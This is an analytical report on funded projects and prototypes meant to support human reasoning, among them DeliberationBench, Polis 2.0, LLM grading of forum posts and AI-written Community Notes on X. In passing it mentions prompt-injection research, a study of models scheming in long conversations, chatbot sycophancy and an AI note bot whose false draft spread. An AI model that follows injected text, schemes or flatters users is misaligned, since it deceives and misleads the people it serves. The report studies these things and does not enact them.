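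Several grants have little to do with human reasoning. Branton DeMoss and Simon Bührer are compressing neural networks so that AI can run on personal hardware. Carlos Guerrero Alvarez and Goutham Nalagatla are studying how long conversations can lead models to scheme. An earlier grantee did model security research on prompt injection, in which hostile text, perhaps on a web page, gets a model to follow instructions its user never gave. The grantee traced this to models misidentifying who is speaking to them, and the project led to a paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

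The same is true of some work on how models reason. Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* reports that Giovanni Maria Occhipinti could tell with over 90% accuracy, from a model's internal activity, whether its written reasoning was faithful. This method could help people who check AI systems. Hunar Batra steered small models into patterns of activity seen in models with more training in reasoning, and one of the small models then solved 60% of the hard problems it had previously failed. Steering of this kind mainly makes a model better at solving problems.

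There is a case for funding such projects, since people who rely on AI need it to be honest and secure. But laboratories and AI safety funders already pay for this research, so funding it fits less well with the argument that Cosmos supports work that others don't.

### What counts as autonomy

David Hurley's Viva clearly fits the Cosmos Institute's idea of autonomy, in which people decide for themselves. It is a voice examiner that asks users to defend their ideas and judges them against standards written by experts. An architect who wants to replace a car park with housing would have to explain where the cars will go, and couldn't rely on a paragraph written by a chatbot.

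Other projects in the autonomy track protect kinds of independence that don't require people to think for themselves. Wazeer Zulfikar's Memory Anchors is a wearable device that helps elderly people remember social interactions. It may help them live independently by doing some of their remembering for them. Running AI on a personal computer makes its owner independent of technology companies, but the owner can still accept every answer without thinking.

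Junior Okoroafor's Meta-Preference Alignment tests whether AI respects people's higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what they want to want. A man who often orders takeaway but wishes he cooked more would want an assistant that suggests recipes. An assistant that did this perfectly would serve his values well, but it would also leave him with fewer reasons to work out what they are, which is the habit Cosmos fears people will lose.

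The funding category "autonomy-preserving AI" therefore covers practising judgement, controlling one's data and devices, and having AI act on one's wishes. These aims can conflict, and a project can achieve one without helping with the others. A funder could ask each applicant which decision the user will still make and how anyone could check. Kristine Pashin could readily answer for Benchcraft, her lab notebook, which requires a scientist's own judgement before it offers an AI interpretation.

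### Do people want to be asked?

Benchcraft preserves judgement by making users write down their own explanation of a result before they see the AI's. A chemist who sees an unexpected result might write that the sample was contaminated, which gives her a view of her own to compare with the AI's. Viva preserves judgement by asking questions, and Priori by showing choices that the user would otherwise miss. But the chemist can type anything to get past Benchcraft's first screen, Viva's questions don't help someone who lacks the knowledge to answer them, and users can ignore Priori's controls.

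The main objection is that people may prefer a tool that simply answers. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, some experts expected people to keep letting opaque systems decide for them because it is convenient. In their study, Morris and Maes instructed their AI assistant to guide students with questions instead of giving direct answers, but students often ignored the questions and typed about five words at a time. One told it, "stop asking me questions, I just want to know what you think."

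Nine of the 12 students who used AI repeated the assistant's exact terms when they presented their designs. When asked about one decision, a student said the chat had suggested it and "it seemed like a good idea". People evidently don't always think for themselves when an AI system asks them questions.

*Why Hobbled AI Tutors Do Not Prepare Students for Real Learning* (2026) describes a teacher's similar experience. The teacher carefully built a tutor that answered questions with more questions, then tried using it as a tired student with a deadline would. The tutor worked as intended but was annoying, because a tired student wants a clear explanation.

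Some learners dislike being offered the answer. Three participants in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, found such an offer demotivating because it suggested that the tutor lacked confidence in them. Two of them were talking about an AI tutor. So preferences vary between people, and probably also for the same person at different times of day.

A tool could ask users fewer questions and time them better. The system in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) asks users to decide only the essential points of a project and lets them answer "DontCare". Users also say how certain they are about each decision, and the system explains more when they are unsure. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), users prefer to adjust an AI system in a separate settings area instead of being interrupted during a task. Priori's controls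 are beside the answer, so they don't interrupt, but people in a hurry may never look at them.

If an AI system asks only about what matters, and also decides what matters, it could skip an assumption that the user would have questioned. William Fang's Hold Me To It takes a more promising approach by letting students set their own limits on how they use AI. A student might decide on Sunday that the AI may criticise her essay but not write any of it, and the tool would hold her to that on Thursday night. This respects her preferences, but gives more weight to the ones she had when she wasn't tired.

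Such a limit protects her autonomy if, at the end of the term, she writes better essays without AI than students who used an ordinary chatbot. If she doesn't, the tool has only made her work harder. Long-term studies are therefore more useful than asking users which tool they like. Several of the 2026 grants could help answer this question, including Joshua Pham's field study of when personal AI returns people to their own questions and Laura Wittig's research on how an AI system's memory of its users affects their autonomy.

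A team at the University of Oxford built Consider, a tool that lets people discuss moral questions they feel unable to raise with anyone else. A user states an opinion, chooses how disagreeable the AI should be, and argues with it for ten minutes before getting feedback. The team showed it to 16 experts in philosophy, psychology and other fields. According to Cosmos, the experts instinctively tried to win the argument instead of using the tool to reflect. This is one of the more useful results that Cosmos has published, because the team plans to use it in the next version.

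### Chosen successes and small grants

Cosmos Institute presents six past projects as inspiration for applicants: Priori, Thought Refractor, MoSaIC, TLM-1, the prompt-injection research and Campus, a tool for learning through projects. Their listed results are papers, companies, a fellowship and a contest win. These are real achievements, but Cosmos picked the six because they had results, and they make up about 6% of the 105 projects it announced before 2026, so they are weak evidence of how a typical grant turns out. None of the listed results is evidence that a tool's users reason better.

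It is also hard to know how much the grants contributed. Morris and Maes thank an MIT design fellowship for supporting their study but don't mention Cosmos. The grant may have paid for earlier work on MoSaIC, but a few thousand dollars is a small part of the cost of a PhD.

Independent comment on the grants is scarce and comes mostly from readers of the Cosmos newsletter. One reader admired the 2026 projects as parts of a shared system for establishing what to believe, but asked where they would meet. Many of the 80 prototypes, each built in 90 days, will probably never connect. Another reader asked the founder, Brendan McCord, whether Cosmos was just replacing one set of defaults with its own. McCord accepted, in a reply published by Cosmos Institute, that autonomy, truth-seeking and decentralisation are substantive commitments. He sees them less as a single moral doctrine than as conditions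 that moral life depends on. That is a reasonable defence of letting people choose, but it doesn't settle how much a tool should push someone who has chosen the quick answer.

The small size of the grants limits what grantees can test, but $10,000 could pay the participants in a useful first experiment if the grantee works unpaid. Morris and Maes paid their participants $25 each, or $900 in total. An 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups (half a standard deviation) requires about 128 people, who would cost $3,200 at the same rate. The same chance of detecting a small difference (a fifth of a standard deviation) requires nearly 800 people and about $20,000. A grant of $1,000 would cover only 40 people, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

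## Prototypes tested in experiments and surveys

Andreas Stuhlmüller asked the hackathon's participants how they would know whether a tool improves people's thinking. Answering that question requires data collected according to a plan, and few projects have such data.

Three projects by FLF fellows produced sizeable datasets. DeliberationBench, the only one to measure an effect on people, is a randomised experiment on how chatbots change opinions. Polis 2.0 ran a large survey about AI, and Epistemic Evals used language models to rate forum posts.

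### DeliberationBench

A chatbot that changes someone's mind may have informed them or manipulated them, and the size of the change doesn't show which. The direction of the change doesn't help much either, because people who disagree about a wealth tax will also disagree about whether it is good to increase others' support for one.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing chatbots with a process that most people would accept as fair, the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then take the survey again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if it had time to consider the subject properly.

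The argument for this standard is that talking to people who disagree is not a partisan practice. Earlier studies also found that participants in these discussions learn facts, and they probably change their minds for reasons they accept. If chatbots shift opinions in the same direction as the discussions do, that is some evidence that the chatbots' influence is benign. FLF supported the work, as did Cosmos and FIRE through a joint grant, so it appealed to funders with quite different outlooks.

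The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics concerned chatbot design, and the rest were political subjects such as taxes, voting rules and energy. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each person a topic and one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the others chatted with it about travel. The travel group was necessary because merely using a chatbot might change people's views on how chatbots should behave.

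Participants rated their support for each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the chatbot conversation. The researchers then tested whether the changes in average support were related to those in the original poll across all the proposals. For example, if support for ranked-choice voting rose by 0.4 points after the chatbot conversations and by 0.6 in the poll, that would count towards a match, while a rise of 0.3 with the chatbots and a fall of 0.5 in the poll would count against one.

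They were related for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that a relationship at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time if none existed. The travel group showed no significant relationship (p = 0.46 and 0.26), but it was only a third as large, so a weak relationship would have been harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be more convincing.

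The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said they had changed their views. The average person's rating moved by 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on those about chatbots. Some of that movement is noise, since people seldom give identical answers twice, but ratings moved significantly more than in the travel group.

The chatbots did not reproduce one of the best-known effects of Deliberative Polls, which is to bring people's views closer together:

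| Change in opinions | Deliberative Polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ratings (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on political questions, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Average opinion can follow the polls while individuals' opinions move apart. If ten people rate a proposal at 5, and a chatbot moves five of them to 4 and five to 6, the average is still 5 but the group is divided. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter users by agreeing with them more than a political opponent would, though their data can't confirm this. The evidence that the conversations themselves pushed opinions apart is also weak, because the increase in spread wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

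Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower marks on most measures, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how the six models changed people's views. Asking users whether they liked a prototype may therefore be a very poor way to learn how it affected their beliefs.

### Objections to the standard

A Deliberative Poll may itself be biased. Experts choose what goes into the briefing material, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this with perfect neutrality. The method also comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the study's data are American. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration and other issues where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

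A more serious difficulty is that a chatbot might give better advice than the poll did. Suppose a 2021 poll increased support for hydrogen fuel, and a chatbot with later figures on the fuel's cost reduces that support. The benchmark would give the chatbot a lower score, even if the new figures are correct.

The researchers reply that a match with the polls is only initial evidence of good influence, and that each large difference needs its own investigation. They would be especially suspicious if a chatbot moved opinions in a way that benefited its developer. They also advise against training models to match the polls. These replies are sensible, but they mean that the benchmark can help find cases worth investigating and doesn't measure how well a model informs people.

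The chatbots' results could closely match the polls even if nobody reasoned well, because briefing booklets and language models both draw heavily on mainstream expert opinion and could both push people towards it. Researchers could check this by giving another group a one-sided leaflet that repeats the usual expert view. If the leaflet matched the polls as closely as the chatbots did, researchers could not use the benchmark to distinguish informing people from persuading them. They could also give participants a short factual quiz before and after the conversation to see whether those who changed their minds had learned anything.

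DeliberationBench tested ordinary chatbots with almost no special instructions, not a new reasoning tool. Hewitt and colleagues have published their code and data, so another fellow could add a prototype as a seventh option and test, for example, whether a tool that asks questions brings people closer together than a standard chatbot does.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis, the open-source platform that one hackathon project resembled, shows participants one short statement at a time. They choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add their own statements. They cannot reply to a statement directly, which removes one common cause of quarrels in online discussions.

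The software groups people by how they vote, in a process that Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, describes in detail:

1. It records the votes in a large table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
2. It finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, a technique called principal component analysis. This gives each person a position on a flat map, where people who vote alike are close together.
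3. It divides the map into groups with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups settle.
4. It tries different numbers of groups, from two to five, and reports the number that fits best, with some smoothing so that the result doesn't keep changing as votes arrive.

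Polis then looks for statements that every group supports. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. (The project is the nonprofit that maintains Polis.) For each group, the software calculates

(number who agree + 1) ÷ (number of votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes a neutral starting value of one half, and stop one or two early votes from producing a score of 0 or 1.

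Suppose 98 people in Group A and 28 people in Group B vote on two statements about AI:

| | "Ban AI in schools" | "Teach children to check what AI tells them" |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95 of 98 agree: 96 ÷ 100 = 0.96 | 74 of 98 agree: 75 ÷ 100 = 0.75 |
| Group B | 5 of 28 agree: 6 ÷ 30 = 0.20 | 20 of 28 agree: 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70 |
| Overall agreement | 79% | 75% |
| **Score** | 0.96 × 0.20 = **0.19** | 0.75 × 0.70 = **0.53** |

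The ban has more supporters overall, but both groups like the statement about teaching, so it scores almost three times as high. Because the groups' levels of support are multiplied, a small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low, however popular it is with everyone else.

The result depends on how the software groups participants. If it split Group A into two equal halves with the same opinions, the score for the teaching statement would fall from 0.53 to about 0.39, even though no one had changed their vote. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the measure can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

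Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 Polis conversations and got a different number from Polis's in 42 of them. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so its groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct, but recommends that organisers do their own analysis once voting has finished.

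### What Americans told Polis 2.0 about AI

The team behind Polis 2.0, a newer version of the platform, used it to survey more than 1,000 Americans. Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill report in *Polis 2.0* that they filled quotas for characteristics such as gender, region and income to make the sample resemble the country. The sample still had slightly too many Democrats and too few people aged 18 to 24.

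Participants cast 87,317 votes, an average of 77 each. The team wrote about 150 statements to start the discussion, and participants added about 1,000 more. Moderators removed another 300.

The software sorted people into two groups. The larger one, with 773 people, had a higher share of Democrats and independents, wanted many kinds of AI regulation and worried about what AI was already doing to people's humanity. The smaller group, with 273 people, had a higher share of Republicans and was more hopeful about AI and somewhat more concerned about government overreach.

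Both groups supported many of the same statements. They wanted social media companies to label posts made by AI, and they thought children should learn to think for themselves before using AI. They also agreed that "AI must be regulated to prevent misuse", even though the smaller group worried more about government. Participants considered privacy and surveillance the most important topic, followed by regulation, deepfakes and misinformation, jobs, and education. The team also produced a consensus statement that a company that replaces people with AI should at least help them retrain or give them fair severance pay.

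These results are useful to a politician looking for a popular policy, but they are less precise than one would expect from the number of votes. The average person voted on less than 7% of the roughly 1,150 statements, and the average statement received about 76 votes. If those votes were divided in proportion to group size, only 20 came from the smaller group. When 14 of 20 people agree, the usual margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

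Agreement is also common on Polis whatever the subject. In the 119 conversations that Gelauff studied most closely, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their authors had more agreement than disagreement. The software always reports at least two groups, so finding two is weak evidence that a population is divided. People can also agree on a vague statement while disagreeing about what it requires. Someone who wants a licence for every large model and someone who wants only a law against fraud can both vote to "prevent misuse".

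Polis normally shows popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposes, if both divide the groups equally. From March 2025 to July 2026, which includes the whole FLF fellowship, a bug gave all statements equal priority. If the survey used the same code during that time, the bug may have made it fairer by giving unpopular statements more votes.

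### Why an opinion survey doesn't test reasoning

The survey recorded what people thought, but not whether Polis helped them think better. It had no comparison group, so participants might have reached the same opinions with an ordinary questionnaire. Widespread agreement doesn't show better thinking either, because most of the statements have no correct answer and a large majority can agree on something false.

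Polis's purpose isn't entirely clear. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that observers have asked whether Polis is meant to survey a population or develop consensus. Participants may see some results while they are still voting, which could help them understand one another. But it could also influence their votes, which is a defect in a survey.

Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat that came closer to testing the platform. A nationally representative sample saw a summary produced by Polis and others produced by different methods. People felt better represented by the summary from a method in computational social choice, the study of how to combine preferences by computer, than by the Polis summary. Feeling represented is a reasonable aim for a democratic tool, but it doesn't show that people reasoned better.

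A researcher could test whether Polis 2.0 helps people form accurate beliefs about each other. Half of the participants would read its report on AI, and the other half would ask an ordinary chatbot what Americans think of AI. Everyone would then estimate the shares of Democrats and Republicans who support labelling AI posts. The better tool would be the one whose users gave estimates closer to the results of a separate survey.

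### Language models as judges of forum posts

Epistemic Evals tried to automate the judgement itself. Alejandro Botas and Matt Brooks collected posts and comments from the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. Botas used language models to grade every fourth post since the start of 2024. A model received each post with marking instructions and relevant passages from earlier posts, then gave it a score from 1 to 10.

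The models graded qualities such as the soundness of the reasoning, the strength of the evidence and whether the level of detail suited the reader. Botas left out accuracy because it was hard to define in a way a model could grade. The omission is important because a post can be carefully argued from evidence that looks strong and still be wrong.

To check the grades, Botas compared them with karma, the score a post receives from readers' votes. The grades were more closely related to karma when he used more capable models in the GPT-5 series, and also when he gave more careful instructions. He took this as a sign that the grades reflected quality to some extent, though he called karma a flawed proxy for it.

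But many things besides quality also raise karma. Suppose posts by famous authors average 60 karma and posts by unknown authors average 20. A model that recognised the famous authors and gave their posts an 8, and all other posts a 5, would agree well with karma without assessing any arguments. Botas acknowledged that a post's text may reveal who wrote it. He also found that the models' ratings of an author's fame were somewhat more closely related to their grades for quality than to their grades for features that attract attention, such as a clickable title. He thought this might be reassuring about the forum, but one would also expect it if the models gave posts higher quality grades because their authors were famous.

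Readers raised similar doubts. One suspected that the grades measured tone or complex language, which also attract karma. Another pointed out that a post of news and job listings had received a particularly high grade. Botas agreed that the models were probably worse judges than the forum's readers, but argued that rough grades are still useful where there are no votes, such as before publication.

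In a separate analysis, Brooks matched people who wrote similar comments and used a model to describe what they had in common. The model described one pair as intellectually aligned, but one of the two replied that they disagreed on far too much for that. The model had apparently treated an interest in the same subjects as agreement.

A good judge should also ignore irrelevant information. The forum post gives no figure for how much such information moved the grades. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested models that judge whether requests and answers are safe, and found that adding completely irrelevant text barely changed most models' performance. That is encouraging, but judging safety is a different task, and a famous name is harder to ignore than random text because it often goes with good work.

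People are not necessarily better than language models at ignoring such cues. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked 505 people to look for logical fallacies in news comments. Everyone saw the same comments, but the labels attributed them to a human, an AI or some combination of the two, and a fifth group served as a control. The labels biased people more than they biased language models. If Botas followed his own suggestion of asking philosophers to grade the same posts, he would therefore need to hide the names from them too.

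Botas could easily test the models directly by having them grade 200 posts three times, once with the real author's name, once with an invented name and once with no name. The average difference would show how much the name affects the grade. He could also insert a known error into half of the posts and see whether their grades fell.

Robert Gordon has already used the grades in Winnow, his writing tool. He added a template in which five AI reviewers comment on drafts, based on qualities associated with higher karma. Writers who follow this advice may argue better, or may only learn what the forum's readers like to upvote.

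### Other tests by grantees

Rhea Karty used a Cosmos grant to build Replication Radar, which looks for academic fields whose findings may be unreliable. It checks for warning signs such as small samples, groups of authors who mostly cite each other, and retracted papers that later work still relies on. Cosmos Institute reports that Karty tested it on psychology, using only data from before the field's replication crisis, in which many well-known results failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. The tool detected most of the papers involved.

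Testing a tool on past events is a good idea because the correct answers are known, but Karty also knew them when choosing the warning signs. As with the retraction detector, the result would mean more with a count of false alarms. It would also help to run a second test on a field that Karty hadn't used to design the tool.

Some grantees have run experiments on people. In Cathy Fang's randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day. The chatbot had an expressive voice for some and a formal one for others, and conversations were open-ended, personal or impersonal. The trial came before Fang's Cosmos grant and didn't test reasoning. Steve Rathje, whose grant is for a chatbot that is enjoyable without being flattering, has published research suggesting that flattery from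 AI makes people more confident. Neither Fang nor Rathje has yet reported whether their Cosmos-funded tools improve users' judgement.

### What a sufficient test would need

A convincing test would randomly assign people to the new tool or an ordinary chatbot and measure something with a correct answer. If people choose their own tool, those who pick the reasoning tool may already be more careful thinkers. Without the chatbot group, a builder can't tell whether the tool's special features helped or whether any modern language model would have done as well. If the test measures only satisfaction or changes of opinion, a persuasive tool that misleads people can pass.

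*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how simple such an experiment can be. The researchers recruited 557 people to work out a hidden rule with help from a chatbot, and the median participant finished in under six minutes. Some participants got feedback that tended to confirm their guesses, and some got feedback that tended to contradict them. Others used unmodified GPT. The researchers recorded whether people found the rule and how confident they felt, so they could tell if a chatbot made people more confident without making them right more often.

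Confidence deserves its own measurement because a person can be right as often as someone else and still have worse judgement. Suppose Alice and Ben each judge ten claims and get six right. Alice says she is 60% sure every time, and Ben says 90%. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, takes the square of the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages the results:

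- Alice: (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24
- Ben: (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33

Lower is better, so Alice wins. She is well calibrated, which means her confidence matches how often she is right. A tool that made Ben as well calibrated as Alice would be valuable even if he still got only six answers right, because he would know when to check before acting.

A third group can show which part of a tool produces a benefit, as a group using Tan's paper worksheets could for Confidence Interval. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), researchers randomly assigned half of their participants to discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI model, a quarter to receive written information, and a quarter to have an unrelated conversation. The researchers published their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable outcome afterwards.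 They also hid an instruction in the survey that only a language model was likely to follow, and excluded the ten entries that followed it. Anyone who recruits participants online to study human reasoning now needs a check like this, because answers from chatbots would make the results unreliable.

A Cosmos grant of $10,000 could pay the participants in such a test. Suppose people using an ordinary chatbot judge a claim correctly 60% of the time, and a builder hopes to raise this to 70%. The builder would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if each person judges one claim, and fewer if each judges several. The participants in *Label Over Logic?* received $4 for about 26 minutes. At that rate, 700 people would cost $2,800, plus the recruitment website's fees.

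Studies of tools that aim to strengthen people's own judgement also need to test users some weeks later, without any AI. A tool would fail the Cosmos Institute's standard of autonomy if, for example, a student judged 70% of claims correctly with it but only 55% in the later test, and would have judged 60% correctly had she never used it.

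## AI-written Community Notes on X

Nathan Young and Robert Gordon, two of FLF's fellows, tested their prototype publicly on X instead of recruiting people for an experiment. The prototype is a bot that drafts Community Notes, X's volunteer-written corrections. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X publishes the notes and ratings, so anyone can count how often raters approve of a bot's notes.

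### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. It uses a technique called matrix factorisation, which *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) also describes, to find the numbers that best predict everyone's ratings:

predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + (*v* × *s*)

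- *m* is the average rating across all notes.
- *g* is how generous this rater usually is.
- *h* is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint.
- *v* is the rater's viewpoint, and *s* is the note's slant towards one viewpoint.

The software calculates *v* from whom each rater tends to agree with, using no information about their politics. In practice, negative values match left-leaning raters and positive values match right-leaning ones. X shows a note if *h* is high enough.

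Suppose the average rating is 0.3, the threshold for *h* is 0.4, and all raters are equally generous, with a viewpoint of either −1 or +1:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 40 of 50 (0.80) | 76 of 80 (0.95) |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 35 of 50 (0.70) | 3 of 20 (0.15) |
| Support among all raters | 75% | 79% |
| Slant (*s*) | −0.05 | −0.40 |
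| Helpfulness (*h*) | 0.75 − 0.3 = **0.45** | 0.55 − 0.3 = **0.25** |
| Result | Shown | Not shown |

Note B has more supporters, but the model attributes most of their support to slant. As with Polis's formula for consensus, a large group can't decide the result just by outnumbering a small one.

The real calculation also pulls *h* towards zero. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that this penalty is fixed, so it matters most for notes with few ratings. If the penalty had the same effect as two extra average ratings, Note A would score 0.44 with 100 ratings but only 0.38 with ten, and would fail. Most notes never get a verdict, because too few people rate them or because their support comes from one side.

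The rule selects notes that both sides agree on, so it can let through a false note that both believe or block a true note that one side dislikes.

### What X opened to AI systems

X announced in July 2025 that it would accept notes from AI systems, and it admitted the first system on 2 September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) set out the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They run Community Notes, so they are describing and assessing their own system.

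Any developer with a verified email address and phone number can enter a bot. It first writes 50 trial notes, and software checks that the links work, that the notes aren't abusive, and that enough of them address the post's claim without adding opinion. After that, the bot's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that X shows minus the number that raters reject, divided by all its notes. For example, a bot with 15 notes shown and 5 rejected out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may write 50 notes a day. At 20%, it may write 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on a similar measure.

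Bots can write notes only on posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or indirectly, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. X labels the notes as AI-generated, and people still do all the rating.

Software still influences which notes people get to rate. X's own bot, the Community Writer, discards drafts it predicts will fail and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. X has also made the distinction between human and AI notes less clear. In Collaborative Notes, which it introduced in February 2026, Grok writes a draft and revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

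### The fellows' bot

Young's *World's First AI Community Note* (2025) describes how the bot handled a post in September 2025:

1. X sent it a post for which enough members of Community Notes had requested a note.
2. Perplexity, an AI search tool, looked for relevant articles and summarised them with citations.
3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a note with a link.
4. Claude checked that the text of the linked page supported the note.
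5. Claude discarded the note if the post was rhetorical or sarcastic, if the correction was minor, or if the note said that something hadn't happened instead of describing something that had.

The last filter was meant to fix a persistent problem in which the bot repeatedly denied that an event had happened after seeing only a handful of search results. The instructions give the example of rumours that President Trump had died. A bad note calls the rumours false, while a good one says only that, according to Reuters, he was golfing on 29 August 2025. Readers can then draw their own conclusion, and the note stays accurate even if the news changes later.

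Young wrote, citing a lead engineer at X, that the bot produced the first AI note "ever to be approved by the public". The claim is plausible, since X had admitted its first AI writer only three weeks before he published. He reported that people had seen the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in those three weeks. A later, second-hand report gives a total of over 2.5 million by early 2026, which Young's own account does not confirm.

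Young doubted that he and Gordon would have done the work without money from FLF and the investor Jaan Tallinn. But X had invited everyone to take part, and the number of notes from AI writers rose from 93 in September to 1,656 in October, so someone else would probably have got a note approved within weeks. The fellowship's more useful contribution was that Young published the code, the instructions and a frank list of faults while he still called the bot "mediocre".

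Steve Isley's Open Note Network addresses the lack of space in notes. Young's instructions limit a note to 280 characters, which is enough to correct a date but not to explain why two crime statistics disagree. Isley's system links its notes to longer fact checks so that a doubtful reader can follow the reasoning. This gives volunteers more to read before they rate a note, and if AI wrote both the note and the fact check, the fact check does not independently support the note. The project's feedback form describes it as "an extremely BETA product" and invites questions about particular notes.

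### Do people prefer notes written by AI?

The two most detailed independent comparisons seem to disagree. In *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Purnell examined all 423,915 notes in X's data from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X showed AI notes twice as often as human ones. Li and Bakker, at MIT, ran their own bot for three months and found that X showed the bot's notes less often than human notes on the same posts.

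| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown, all posts (Purnell) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Shown, as a share of notes with a verdict (Purnell) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Shown, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median number of ratings, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 22 | 51 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of posts. People can write notes on any post, including those few volunteers will see, whereas bots get posts that users have already flagged. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's sample, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, the same rate Purnell found for AI notes in general. Purnell's comparison therefore can't show that AI writes better notes.

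Li and Bakker's raw figures have the opposite bias. When a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first in 66% of cases, so it had more time to collect ratings and was penalized less for having few ratings. To correct for this, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and the human notes 0.18.

The advantage was small. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time. The advantage was largest among politically moderate raters. It was also larger for posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and negligible for posts about AI-generated content.

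The best human writers do better than a typical bot. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) lists the ten writers with the most notes rated helpful since September. A bot with the randomly assigned name Zesty Walnut Grackle came first, with 174 of its 1,143 notes rated helpful (15%). Five of the nine people on the list had higher success rates, including one with 53 of 69 (77%).

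Raters' most distinctive complaint about AI notes is that the posts didn't need them. In Li and Bakker's study, raters made this complaint in 37% of their critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The bot often took a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it. Young had added his sarcasm filter for the same reason.

### Accuracy

Approval rates don't measure accuracy. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that medical professionals judged 98% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, but that sample predates AI writers. The evidence on AI notes is less direct. Li and Bakker found that AI notes cited somewhat more reliable sources than human notes, and that critical raters called AI notes incorrect 24% of the time and human notes 23% of the time.

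The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found many errors in the AI-written drafts. In CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), it reported that one bot said a September 2025 event took place "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Human raters stopped that note from appearing. The hackathon's retraction detector had made a similar mistake about dates.

A false note can still spread even if raters never approve it. In October 2025, the bot Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that a television clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The clip was new, and raters never approved the note. But volunteers can see drafts, and screenshots of this one spread widely enough for Senator Ted Cruz to repeat the claim in a post he later deleted. The bot eventually corrected itself. X's success rates don't count this kind of harm, because X never published the note.

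### Speed and the spread of false posts

Notes can reduce the spread of misleading posts, but they have little effect once most people have seen the post. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. However, *Needs More Ratings* cites findings that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, and that the program's gradual introduction reduced engagement with misinformation only slightly overall.

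These findings are compatible. Suppose a false post would get 10,000 reposts without a note. If a note appears after 8,000 and cuts the remaining 2,000 by 46%, it prevents 920 reposts, or 9% of the total. If it appears after 4,000, the same percentage cut prevents 2,760, three times as many.

AI can draft a note in minutes, but early bots had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. X now gives bots with a good record earlier access to posts. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old in the largest feed and ten hours old in the smallest. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes that stayed up on the same post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time.

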